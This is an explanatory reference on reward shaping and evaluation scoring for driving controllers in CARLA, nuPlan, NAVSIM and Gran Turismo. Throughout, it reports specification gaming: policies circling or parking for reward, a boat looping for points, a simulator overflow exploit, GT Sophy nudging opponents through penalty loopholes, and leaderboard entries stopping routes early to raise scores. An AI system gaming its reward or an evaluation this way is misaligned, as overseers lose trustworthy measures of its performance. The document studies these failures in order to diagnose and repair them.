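For the bicycle, if Φ is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, F is the number of metres the bicycle moves toward the goal, and is negative when it rides away. A loop earns 60 − 60 = 0 points. In the row of four positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give a step forward −1 + 3 = 2 points and a step back −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back therefore totals −2 points, the same as without shaping.

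The factor γ in the formula is easy to overlook, but omitting it can reward detours. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that a designer rewards the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the bicycle gains 60 points now and loses 60 points a hundred steps later, the loss is discounted to about 22 points, so the detour yields a net gain of about 38. Including γ removes this gain, although individual rewards may look odd. For example, a bicycle that stands still 1,000 metres from the goal receives 1,000 − 990 = 10 points at every step. The discounted sum of those points is 1,000, the same total shaping reward that a bicycle receives for riding straight to the goal.

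Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a given task.

Most hints in driving rewards have a different form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts potential-based shaping with direct shaping, which gives the policy the value of Φ at each step instead of the change in Φ. Suppose Φ is −0.5 for each metre between the car and the centre of its lane. With direct shaping, a car that moves one metre off centre for 100 steps to give a cyclist room loses 50 points before discounting. With potential-based shaping, it loses 0.5 points when it moves over and gets them back when it returns.

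### When the guarantee fails or does not help

Crashes complicate the telescoping sum because they end a drive early and leave the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), in the total. Suppose again that Φ is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting. A car that crashes 900 metres into a 1,000-metre drive has 900 points of shaping reward, while a car still waiting at the start has none. To restore the guarantee, the designer has to give every possible ending the same potential, such as zero. The car then receives the missing 100 points when it crashes, but this doesn't encourage crashing, because the shaping total is the same for every drive that ends. The ordinary reward alone determines whether crashing is worthwhile. Without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to reach an end state eventually, which a permanently parked car does not do.

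The guarantee also preserves the faults of the ordinary reward. If speeding is the best policy under that reward, it is still the best policy after shaping is added.

A potential cannot encourage some habits, such as smooth steering. A car that turns its wheel left and then back again returns to the same state, so the potential adds back any reward it had subtracted. A designer who wants smooth steering for the passengers' sake must include it in the ordinary reward, as one of the outcomes that matter.

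Even where the guarantee holds, learning may not get easier. Some algorithms learn Q-values, which are estimates of the return that each action will lead to. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several of these algorithms, adding a potential-based reward produces the same updates as leaving the reward alone and using the potential to set the initial Q-values. This kind of shaping therefore acts as a first guess, which helps if it is good but otherwise has to be unlearned.

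The ideal potential of a state is the best return obtainable from it, but a designer who already knew that value for every state would have little need to train a policy. Ng and colleagues used rough estimates in their experiments. On a grid where each move succeeded 80 per cent of the time, they used the negative of the remaining distance divided by 0.8. Distance is less informative on a road, where a car may be 50 metres from its destination but on the wrong side of a barrier.

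### Habits in driving rewards

Knox and colleagues found hints about how to drive in most of the published driving rewards they reviewed. The table lists some of these hints, each with a situation in which it leads to worse driving. The lane-change situation comes from Knox and colleagues, and the others are just as easy to construct.

| Habit that earns reward | What it usually prevents | When it is bad driving |
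|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the lane centre | Drifting off the road | When a cyclist needs more room |
| Not changing lanes | Collisions with cars alongside | When a pedestrian is behaving unpredictably at the roadside |
| Keeping far from other vehicles | Collisions | When the car has to join a queue |
| Passing other vehicles | Needless delay | When the car ahead is slowing for a crossing |
| Staying out of the oncoming lane | Head-on collisions | When a stopped lorry blocks the road |
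| Steering straight | Swerving | On any bend |

Knox and colleagues cite standard textbook advice to reward outcomes, not the designer's ideas about how to achieve them. They also warn that rewarding such ideas as hints can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the policy can reach. A designer who watches only early progress would count such a hint as a success.

### The Roach reward, term by term

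Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, built Roach to teach other controllers. Roach receives the simulator's exact information about the road and traffic, and controllers that have only a camera learn by imitating it. At each step, its training reward is the sum of five terms:

| Term | Formula | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 − \|v − v*\| / 6 | Driving at the desired speed, v* |
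| Position | −0.5 × metres from the lane centre | Keeping to the middle |
| Rotation | −(angle to the lane, in radians) | Pointing along the lane |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering changes by more than 0.01 | Steering smoothly |
| Ending | −1 − v for a collision, red light or stop sign; −1 for straying from the route or standing too long | Avoiding serious faults |

Speeds are in metres per second, and steering values range from −1 to 1. A car counts as having left the route when it is more than 3.5 metres from the centre of the prescribed lane. It counts as stopped for too long when it stays below 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds.

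The desired speed comes from the hazard detector of CARLA's Autopilot, a driving program with hand-written rules. On a clear road v* is 6 m/s, about 22 km/h. It falls in a straight line to zero as the car approaches a detected hazard, which may be a vehicle, a pedestrian, a red light or a stop sign. For a car that is centred, straight and steady, the reward per step works out as follows:

| Situation | v | v* | Reward |
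|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a clear road | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Driving slowly on a clear road | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Standing on a clear road | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Driving fast on a clear road | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Standing at a red light | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A car waiting at a red light receives as much reward as one driving perfectly. A car moving at 12 m/s receives no more than a parked one, even where 12 m/s would be a sensible speed. The reward also includes nothing for arriving. When the car reached its destination in training, the program assigned it another and the drive continued.

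Zhang and colleagues trace two faults in Roach to the detector. On multi-lane freeways, Roach slows down for cars in neighbouring lanes, because the detector counted them as obstacles during training. If a false alarm lowers v* to 3 m/s, a car that continues at 6 m/s earns 0.5 per step and a car that brakes to 3 m/s earns 1. Roach also tends to collide after right turns, because the detector covers only about 40 degrees and misses vehicles and pedestrians on the right. Zhang and colleagues recommend a better detector, or a less artificial reward that doesn't use one.

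The position term causes trouble whenever a car needs to leave its prescribed lane. If another car has broken down ahead, v* is zero close behind it, so a car that waits there earns 1 point per step. A car that pulls out by 1.5 metres loses 0.75 points per step, and pulling out by more than 3.5 metres ends the drive. A car that stands for more than 90 seconds loses 1 point, but by then, at ten steps per second, it has collected about 900.

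Jaeger and colleagues observed a related failure in their own reproduction of Roach. A route-finding algorithm chooses the lane and where the car must change lanes, without regard to traffic. If another car occupies the new lane, the controller has to stop and wait, which is dangerous on a highway. It often collides instead of stopping. The reward is only part of the cause. When Jaeger and colleagues allowed a policy to leave the prescribed lane, it still followed that lane most of the time, because its input drawing showed the route. It learned to choose its own lane only after they removed the route from the drawing everywhere except at junctions, and then it sometimes took the wrong turn.

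### Waiting at green lights

CARLA's traffic lights are often red for a long time and green for a short one. In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments, one Roach policy stood still at a green light after about 2 million training steps. The car earned nothing until the light turned red, then earned 1 point per step with no risk of a collision.

This can be a good choice for a policy that drives badly. Suppose a light stays green for another 5 seconds and then red for 30. The table gives the discounted return over those 35 seconds, at ten steps per second and with Roach's discount factor of 0.99.

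| What the car does | Discounted return |
|---|---|
| Waits through green and red | 58 |
| Drives at 6 m/s and crashes after 5 seconds | 35 |
| Drives at 6 m/s without fault | 97 |

With these numbers, waiting gives more reward than driving on for any policy that would crash within about nine seconds. A policy that drives well gets more reward by driving on, and in many of the training runs the policy eventually stopped waiting at green lights.

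The fully trained policies still approached green lights more slowly than usual. One slowed from 4 m/s to 3 m/s near the light and accelerated to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that slowing down increased the car's chance of catching the next red light. This is plausible because the car earned about 0.67 per step at 4 m/s and would have earned 1 per step at a red light.

### A wrong target or a trap on the way

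The most severe failure occurred when Jaeger and colleagues increased the mini-batch, the set of training steps that the algorithm averages over each time it adjusts the policy, from 256 to 1,024 steps. The Roach reward's DS fell from 34 to 2. On many routes, the policy had converged to not driving. By the end of training, it had started to learn to accelerate but not yet to steer.

Under this reward, standing still on a clear road earns 0 points per step, while good driving earns up to 1. But a policy that learns to accelerate before it learns to steer does worse than a parked car. At 3 m/s it earns 0.5 per step for speed and loses 0.5 for every metre from the lane centre, so its reward is negative beyond one metre. If it drifts steadily from the centre to the 3.5-metre limit, it averages about −0.4 per step and then loses another point when the drive ends. To do better than parking, the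 policy has to learn to use the pedals and the steering at roughly the same time.

The circling bicycle has a different problem, because its reward makes circling better than arriving. A designer can distinguish the two problems by calculating what the intended driving would earn:

| Learned behaviour | What it earns | What the intended behaviour earns | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle circles | 60 points per loop, without limit | 1,000 points, once | The best policy is wrong |
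| Car stays parked on a clear road | 0 per step | Up to 1 per step | Learning is stuck |

Better learning makes the bicycle circle more reliably, so its designers have to change the reward. A change in the training method may be enough to get the parked car moving. Waiting at green lights falls between these cases. A flawless driver at 6 m/s would earn no extra reward by stopping at a red light, but small steering deductions and any risk of a crash mean that driving earns slightly less than waiting at one. Even the best policy under the Roach reward might therefore slow down for some green lights.

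Potential-based shaping solves the bicycle's problem but isn't guaranteed to solve the parked car's, because the theorem is about which policies are best, not how an algorithm finds them. A designer also couldn't simply rewrite Roach's speed, position and rotation terms as potentials. Their total would then be the same for every policy, and since the remaining terms only deduct points, nothing would reward the car for driving. The designer would first have to add an ordinary reward for getting somewhere.

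A controller can also learn to drive well when bad driving would maximize its reward. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier controller that was penalized for collisions and for leaving the road but not rewarded for progress. In traffic that reacts to the car, never moving would maximize that reward. The controller learned to drive because its designers also trained it to imitate human drivers, and because cars in replayed traffic don't react and run into a parked car.

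Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that averaging over a larger mini-batch smooths out the random variation that might otherwise push a policy out of a trap. But their larger-batch runs also made only a quarter as many updates, because they collected four times as many steps before each round of updates and kept the total at 10 million. A policy that had just begun to accelerate might have learned to drive in a longer run. Still, policies trained with their own plain reward for route progress did better under the same change, so fewer updates are not always harmful.

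### The case for dense rewards

At the smaller mini-batch size, the detailed Roach reward worked better than the plain one and gave more consistent results. Over five training runs, the standard deviation of DS was 7 with the Roach reward and 11 with the plain one. Zhang and colleagues also report that the speed term helped training substantially, despite its flaws. Early driving controllers had learned from simple rewards, such as forward speed with the drive ending at the first fault, but only on roads without other traffic. Several teams found that such rewards gave too little guidance once other cars were present.

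Jaeger and colleagues argue that a reward based on hand-written rules limits the policy to the performance of those rules. Roach's original results suggest that the limit is not strict. Roach outperformed the Autopilot even though the Autopilot's detector set the desired speed in Roach's reward, probably because the reward's other terms and the penalties for crashing gave Roach information that the detector lacked. The comparison used routes without the dangerous situations included in later CARLA tests, so it is weaker evidence about difficult traffic.

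Training can also include hints outside the reward. When one of Roach's training drives ended in a collision, the algorithm adjusted the policy towards braking in the 100 steps before the collision. When a drive ended because the car had stood still too long, the algorithm adjusted the policy towards accelerating. These adjustments may be wrong in a particular case, but a policy can't accumulate them the way it can accumulate points at a red light.

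Jaeger and colleagues trained with an algorithm that adds up rewards over long stretches of a drive, so it can learn from progress that comes well after the action that caused it. They expect a plain reward to be harder to use with algorithms that learn mainly from predictions about the next step, but they did not test any such algorithms.

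## How scoring rules reward unwanted speed

Driving faster is often better, because passengers want to arrive and a car that crawls along a fast road endangers the people behind it. Speed becomes a shortcut when it raises the reward or the score without improving the trip. This can happen in at least four ways. A formula may reward speed regardless of the car's direction, or penalise slowness but not excessive speed. It may also count collisions per trip, which favours short trips, or stop counting before the consequences of driving too fast occur.

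### Payment for speed in any direction

The simplest reward for speed pays the car in proportion to its current speed at every step. Over a whole drive, the payments add up to

v₁Δt + v₂Δt + v₃Δt + … = distance travelled

where Δt is the length of a step. A car can cover a great distance without getting anywhere. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it drives about 126 metres per lap and finishes each lap where it began.

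Circling can earn more than the intended drive because nothing interrupts it. Suppose a car averages 6 m/s on a trip through town, including stops at lights and junctions. In an empty car park, it could drive round a circle of 20-metre radius at a steady 10 m/s. Its sideways acceleration would be 10²/20 = 5 m/s², just above nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.89 m/s². At one point per metre, ten minutes of driving would earn 3,600 points in town and 6,000 on the circle.

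There is little evidence for the best-known example of such a car. Backreaction's *Self-driving car rewarded for speed learns to spin in circles* (2018), a physics blog post mainly about incentives in science, has one sentence on a simulated car that was rewarded for continuously going at high speed and learned to spin rapidly in a circle. The blogger found the case in a list of unintended lessons learned by neural networks, but does not name the list. Researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind keep a well-known list of this kind, and a third-party copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has no entry for a spinning car. The arithmetic shows that the story is plausible, but the post gives no reward formula, simulator or training method.

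The copied list includes two related cases. In one, reported in a tweet, a hobbyist connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded it for speed while discouraging it from hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because a Roomba has no bumpers on the back. In the other, from 2021, a simulated runner called Half Cheetah was rewarded for forward velocity. The learning algorithm raised the velocity by pushing the physics simulator into an overflow error, in which a number grows too large for the program to store. Specifying a direction in the reward rules out circling but doesn't prevent the algorithm from exploiting simulator errors.

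In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI describes a policy it trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players are supposed to finish quickly and ahead of the others. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, not directly by progressing around it, and the targets reappear after a while. The trained policy found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

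CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets rather than for speed, but as with the circling car, the policy can keep collecting points without approaching the finish. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best because it was not potential-based. According to OpenAI, however, the points were the game's own score, and the researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark on the assumption that this score would reflect racing. The policy therefore scored well in both training and evaluation, and a results table would have listed it as better than human.

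The usual repair is to pay for progress along the route:

r = v cos θ

where θ is the angle between the car's direction of travel and the direction of the route. Over a full circle, cos θ averages zero, so a lap earns nothing, provided that the car loses points while it is heading the wrong way, as the circling bicycle did not. Jaeger and colleagues go a step further and make it a principle that the total reward for a drive must be finite. Their car can collect 100 percentage points of route completion and no more, so it has nothing to gain by going round again.

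Rewarding speed alone has also worked. NVIDIA's *Teaching a self-driving car to follow a lane in under 20 minutes* describes a real car that learned on a private road. Its reward was based only on speed, and each drive ended when the safety driver took control. On a road with one lane to follow, more distance means more progress, and the driver would presumably have taken control within seconds if the car had begun to turn in circles. The driver's judgement therefore replaced the terms missing from the reward formula. In the highway-merging experiment, by contrast, the reward was the average speed of all the cars, and one car raised that average by staying parked.

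### Deductions for slowness but not for excess

Under the current rules, version 2.1, CARLA calculates the infraction penalty in its driving score as

P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

where each n is the number of infractions of one kind and c is the coefficient for that kind. One of the listed infractions is failure to keep a minimum speed. The scoring program compares the car with nearby vehicles each time it completes a quarter of the route, and adds up to 0.4 if the car has been slower, depending on the difference. In the worst case, the car incurs the full amount four times:

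P = 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 1/2.6 = 0.38

The scoring rules list no coefficient for exceeding the speed limit. CARLA's sample results file has fields for 12 kinds of event, including minimum-speed infractions, but none for speeding. The table compares drives that all complete their route.

| Drive | Sum of coefficients | DS |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps up with traffic, no faults | 0 | 100 |
| Exceeds the speed limit, no other faults | 0 | 100 |
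| Keeps up with traffic, hits one vehicle | 0.7 | 59 |
| Keeps up with traffic, hits one pedestrian | 1.0 | 50 |
| Far too slow in every quarter, no other faults | 1.6 | 38 |
| Keeps up with traffic, hits a pedestrian and a static object | 1.6 | 38 |

At the maximum penalty for driving too slowly, 1.6, an otherwise faultless drive scores the same as one that hits a pedestrian and a lamp post. A policy that avoided this whole penalty by driving faster would score better even if it hit two more vehicles per route, because those collisions would add only 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. A car that is only slightly slow loses much less.

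Without the minimum-speed rule, a car could drive the whole route at walking pace and score 100. The rule doesn't reward speeding directly, because the score stops rising once the car is as fast as nearby traffic. But it penalises a car only for being too slow. Suppose that a policy can hold its speed only to within 2 m/s. If it aims for the speed of the traffic, it will sometimes be too slow and lose points. If it aims 2 m/s higher, it will never lose points under this rule, even if it exceeds the speed limit. And since the rule compares the car with other vehicles and not with the speed limit, a car that obeys the limit can lose points when the traffic around it is speeding.

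The pressure to drive faster has not always decided the ranking. Jaeger and colleagues compared CaRL with PDM-Lite, a driving program with hand-written rules, under the older 2.0 scoring. The leaderboard counts infractions per kilometre.

| Controller | Average speed (km/h) | Minimum-speed infractions | Route completion (%) | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 12.5 | 7.67 | 100 | 73 |
| CaRL | 16.4 | 1.71 | 82 | 64 |

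CaRL drove 31 per cent faster than PDM-Lite and had less than a quarter as many minimum-speed infractions, but PDM-Lite scored higher because it completed every route and rarely collided. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that PDM-Lite's low speed may have helped it avoid collisions. The comparison cannot establish this, because PDM-Lite is also told which dangerous scenario is coming and with what settings, which no perception system could supply, and has special rules for some scenarios.

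CaRL's extra speed looks like a real improvement. Its average of 16.4 km/h is still slow among cars that drive at up to 80 km/h, and its reward includes a penalty for speeding that DS lacks. The penalty is a factor that falls linearly from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. The car earns reward at a rate equal to its speed multiplied by this factor. The table shows the result for a limit of 30 km/h.

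| Speed (km/h) | Factor | Reward rate with the factor | Reward rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 24 | 32 |
| 34 | 0.5 | 17 | 34 |
| 36 | 0.25 | 9 | 36 |
| 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |

Just above a limit of L km/h, each additional km/h changes the reward rate by 1 − L/8, which is negative for every limit above 8 km/h. On any ordinary road, speeding therefore reduces the reward from the first km/h over the limit. The loss is permanent, because the car can earn the reward for each metre of the route only once. A car that drives the whole route at 34 km/h finishes with 50 points instead of 100, even with no other faults.

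Other designers have set a target speed in the training reward and deducted points for driving above or below it. Roach's target was about 22 km/h, so it learned to drive too slowly for a test that penalises low speed. It had 7.12 minimum-speed infractions, almost as many as PDM-Lite.

A target speed can also be undermined by a neighbouring term. Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt Think2Drive, a 2024 controller whose reward includes both a speed term and a payment of 1 point per metre travelled. The speed term is

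1 − |v − v*| / 7.5

where v* is at most 80 per cent of the speed limit. Driving 1 m/s above the target costs 1/7.5, or about 0.13 points. The controller makes ten decisions per second, so the same 1 m/s brings an extra 0.1 metres per decision, worth 0.1 points. If the program calculates both terms once per decision, exceeding the target is a loss, but only just. Raising the weight on distance from 1 to 1.5 would turn it into a gain.

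nuPlan's score does have a term for the speed limit, but it also measures progress against the recorded human drive, and human drivers often go slightly over the limit to get ahead. When Jaeger and colleagues replayed the human drives exactly, the humans scored 95.9 out of 100 for speed-limit compliance, lower than almost all the planners. A planner that keeps strictly to the limit may therefore be unable to match the progress that nuPlan expects of it.

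### Less time in traffic

A fast car spends less time on the road, so there is less time for something to go wrong. If the hazard is h collisions per second and the route is L metres long, the expected number of collisions per trip is

h × L / v

If h is the same at every speed, doubling the speed halves the number of collisions. But h usually grows with speed because a faster car needs more room to stop. The table gives the expected collisions on a 2 km route for three invented hazards.

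| Speed (m/s) | Constant: h = 0.001 | Proportional: h = 0.0001v | Steeper: h = 0.001 + 0.00001v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Going faster reduces collisions per trip only while the hazard per second rises by a smaller percentage than speed does. With the steeper hazard, this holds up to 10 m/s, but above that the extra danger outweighs the time saved. A policy that speeds up from 5 to 10 m/s therefore has fewer collisions per trip, and the score correctly rewards it.

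The collision count leaves out how hard the car hits. Impact energy grows with the square of speed. If the hazard per second is constant, a car at 20 m/s has half as many collisions per trip as one at 10 m/s, but each has four times the energy, so the expected energy per trip doubles. CARLA applies the same coefficient of 1.0 to a pedestrian collision at any speed, so a policy that halved its collisions by driving faster would raise its score while doing more harm. Roach's reward handles this better because it deducts 1 point plus the car's speed for a collision.

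A constant risk of collision also encourages faster driving. If a collision ends the drive, the policy receives no later rewards. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision at each step therefore multiplies the value of the next step by 0.999, just as a discount factor would. With γ = 0.99, the combined discount factor is about 0.989. This slightly increases the incentive to collect rewards early, which the policy can do by driving faster.

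Whether driving fast reduces a car's exposure to hazards depends on how the test ends. A nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds at any speed, so a fast car faces hazards that arise at a constant rate over time for as long as a slow one does, and it meets more junctions and pedestrians. CARLA's tests end when the car finishes the route, so a fast car spends less time on the road. But the routes that Jaeger and colleagues used each contain between 5 and 21 dangerous scenarios placed along the way, and a fast car must pass through the same scenarios as a slow one with less time to react. Only hazards that depend on elapsed time, such as a careless driver approaching from behind, become rarer on a quicker trip.

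The argument so far rests on arithmetic, not on an observed shortcut. One of CaRL's common failures shows how the incentive could arise. In some scenarios, another car runs a red light at high speed and hits CaRL from behind, and CARLA counts this as CaRL's fault. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate an example in which CaRL tries to get out of the way but accelerates too slowly. More speed there would have raised the score and been better driving. The shortcut would be a general habit of rushing through junctions in case someone runs a light.

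The hazard can also rise abruptly at a particular speed. Roach's input drawing shows the road up to 30 metres ahead. A car braking at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance only from speeds below about 68 km/h. Above that speed, it may be unable to avoid a stationary obstacle even if it brakes as soon as the obstacle comes into view. Jaeger and colleagues found that many infractions happened because fast cars entered the policy's view too late. They extended the view to 78 metres ahead, which is enough to stop from about 110 km/h at the same braking rate. Collisions with vehicles fell from 1.41 to 0.91, though removing most of the route from the drawing also contributed. The safe speed depends on what the controller can see, which none of the three evaluation scores takes into account.

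### Consequences that come too late to count

NAVSIM's four-second plans allow another kind of haste. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards stopped traffic 80 metres ahead. In a careful plan, the car starts braking at once, at a steady rate of about 1.4 m/s², and would stop just short of the queue. In a hasty plan, it holds its speed for the full four seconds. Suppose the rule-based planner, which sets the standard for progress, covers 60 metres.

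| | Careful plan | Hasty plan |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in four seconds (m) | 48.75 | 60 |
| Ego progress, EP | 0.81 | 1 |
| Distance left to the queue (m) | 31.25 | 20 |
| Braking needed afterwards (m/s²) | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| PDMS | 0.92 | 1 |

At the end of the hasty plan, the car is 1.3 seconds from the queue. That is above nuPlan's threshold of 0.95 seconds, so under a similar threshold the plan keeps its points for time to collision. The car then has to brake at 5.6 m/s², harder than the 4.05 m/s² that nuPlan allows for comfort, but the scored period is over. The hasty plan gains 8 points out of 100 by delaying the hard braking until after that period.

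Because NAVSIM replays recorded traffic, its score also misses some consequences of a plan within the four seconds. If the car cuts in front of another vehicle, a real driver might have to brake or swerve, but the recorded vehicle continues along its path. The plan loses points for the cut-in only if the two vehicles collide or the safety margin becomes too small.

While adapting CaRL to nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues found that a longer simulation led policies to drive aggressively for short-term progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. Once a car had finished its route, a crash could no longer reduce its progress.

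Their repair was the constant bonus for surviving each step, which turns the reward into

r* = (1 − s) × r + s × 100/N

Here r is the ordinary reward, N is the number of steps in the simulation, which is 150, and s is the share of the total reward that comes from survival. With s set to 0.6, each step without a serious fault earns 0.4 points, and a perfect drive earns 60 points for survival and 40 for progress. If a car finishes its route and crashes ten seconds into the simulation, it loses the 20 survival points it would have earned over the remaining 50 steps. Under the original reward, it would have lost no more than the one point deducted for a collision.

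The bonus also changes the balance between speed and safety before the car finishes, because a car that crashes now scores less if it reached the crash point sooner. Suppose a car crashes halfway along its route after five seconds. It collects 50 points under the original reward and 40 under the new one, 20 for progress and 20 for survival. A car that crashes at the same point after three seconds still collects 50 under the original reward but only 32 under the new one.

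### Fair play in Gran Turismo

A racing controller is meant to be fast, but it can still drive unacceptably. Sony trained the controller GT Sophy to race against people in the PlayStation game *Gran Turismo Sport*. *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic, 2022) describes a test just over a week before GT Sophy's first public event, held in July 2021. In the test, GT Sophy raced some of the best racers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game. It crashed into them to push them aside and blocked them too aggressively when they tried to pass. The racers warned the team that officials would disqualify GT Sophy from a real event for poor sportsmanship.

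The team had faced the opposite problem earlier. Their first reward deducted points for every collision, regardless of fault, and the car braked near its opponents or gave way to them. To demonstrate the effect, the team trained another policy with a very large collision penalty. The car pulled over, waited until everyone had passed, and then drove round the track alone. A car can reduce its exposure to other traffic by waiting as well as by hurrying, and it will wait if the collision penalty is large enough compared with the reward it loses by waiting.

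The team wanted to penalise only the collisions that GT Sophy caused. In official races, human stewards decide who is to blame, but the program could detect only contact, not who was at fault. The team had too few labelled collisions to train a classifier, so they wrote rules based on those they had and on conversations with stewards. Every version of the rules left some way to hit an opponent without a penalty, and the policies learned to use it.

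As an invented example, suppose that pushing an opponent aside saves time worth 0.5 points, and that the rule deducts 2 points for hitting someone from behind but nothing for a nudge from the side. The policy stops ramming and starts nudging, because each nudge gains the full 0.5 points. Deducting another 0.6 points for any contact turns that gain into a loss of 0.1. The extra deduction can be small because it only has to exceed what the policy gains from a push.

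The reward that the team used at the event worked on this principle. It added up three penalties:

- a small one for any contact with another car, whoever was at fault
- one for running into the car in front, in proportion to the square of the difference in speed
- one for contact that GT Sophy had probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight or colliding in the middle of a turn, which applied only on the Circuit de la Sarthe track

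The penalty for any contact closed the loopholes. Because the other two penalties were more selective, the team could punish clear misconduct heavily without making the car avoid all contact. Squaring the difference in speed makes the penalty for hitting a car 25 times as large when the controller's car is going 10 m/s faster than when it is going 2 m/s faster. CARLA's fixed coefficients do not adjust for this difference.

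At the July event, the GT Sophy cars received two collision infractions and one warning, compared with one infraction for the human drivers. They fell just short of the top team score, and won a second event in October after another round of improvements. The result does not show how much the new penalties contributed, because the team also adjusted other training settings in that last week, trained a new batch of policies and chose the best by testing them.

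MacAlpine and colleagues give two further reasons why a penalty for any contact no longer made the car drive timidly. The first is that larger networks, better learning algorithms and clearer information about nearby cars had enabled GT Sophy to drive close to others without touching them. The penalty therefore discouraged close racing much less.

The other is the choice of training opponents, which the team tested separately. They trained five policies against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them in teams of four against the October version of GT Sophy. Policies trained only against the game's built-in drivers had middling results and caused many collisions. Those trained against aggressive opponents had learned that being near another car usually ends in a crash, so they kept away and were not competitive. Training against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained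 policies gave the best results in both team score and collisions. The team chose the opponents by hand because a penalty that suits one set of opponents can be too weak or too strong for another.

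## When stopping early scores better than finishing

Entrants to CARLA's public leaderboard found a weakness in the scoring rules and programmed their cars to exploit it, whereas GT Sophy learned by trial and error how to push opponents aside without a penalty. According to the organisers' notice on the CARLA Leaderboard website, entrants had worked out that the best way to get a high score was to complete only part of each route and then let the simulation end. The organisers objected that these entrants were no longer trying to finish the route or improve their systems, only to find the best moment to stop. In March 2025 the organisers introduced version 2.1 of the leaderboard, with a new penalty formula meant to make the strategy useless.

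The flaw was in the evaluation score, not in a training reward. CarLLaVA and TransFuser++, two entries whose designers disclosed a stopping rule, had learned to drive by imitation, so no reward could have taught them to stop early. Their designers calculated or tested where stopping would raise the score and added the rule by hand.

### The two penalty formulas

The two versions differ in how they calculate the infraction penalty, P. In version 2.0, as CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* set out, the penalty is a product with one factor for every infraction:

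P = p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …

Each p is the factor for one kind of infraction, and n is the number of infractions of that kind. Version 2.1 uses a sum instead, as given earlier: P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …).

| Infraction | Factor p in 2.0 | Coefficient c in 2.1 | P after one infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
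| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Exceeding a scenario's four-minute limit | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Driving too slowly, per quarter of the route | 0.70 at worst | 0.40 at worst | 0.71 at worst |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A single infraction lowers P by almost the same amount under both formulas, but repeated infractions lower it much more in version 2.0. After five vehicle collisions, P is 0.08 in version 2.0 and 0.22 in version 2.1. After ten, the values are 0.006 and 0.125. In version 2.1, P falls more slowly as infractions accumulate. The organisers call this new penalty linear, which is true only of the sum in the denominator.

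Neither version's rules list a penalty for stopping. If a car takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, the program ends the route and the car keeps the score it has.

### The best place to stop under version 2.0

Suppose a car commits one kind of infraction at random, at a constant rate of r per kilometre. The route is L kilometres long, and the car stops after x kilometres. There are no timeouts or minimum-speed penalties. The figures for this example are this reference's own calculations, not CARLA's.

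The average penalty has a simple form. Multiplying a score by 0.6 has the same effect, on average, as a 40 per cent chance of losing the whole score. Infractions that occur r times per kilometre therefore act like total losses that occur r(1 − p) times per kilometre, and the chance of avoiding them all for x kilometres is e^(−r(1−p)x). The expected score is

DS = 100 × (x/L) × e^(−r(1−p)x)

A short further distance raises route completion by a proportion of 1/x per kilometre and lowers the average penalty by a proportion of r(1 − p) per kilometre. The two balance at

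x = 1 / (r(1 − p))

Driving on raises the expected score until that point and lowers it afterward. The formula doesn't include route length, so a designer can set the stopping distance without knowing how long the secret test routes are.

On an 8.67 km route, a car that hits another vehicle once every two kilometres (r = 0.5, p = 0.6) gets its highest average score by stopping after 1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 5 km. It then averages 57.7 × e^(−1) = 21.2, compared with 100 × e^(−1.734) = 17.7 if it finishes the route.

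Stopping early raises the expected score only if the car drives so badly that the best stopping distance is shorter than the route. With p = 0.6, finishing scores better whenever the expected number of vehicle collisions on the whole route is below 2.5.

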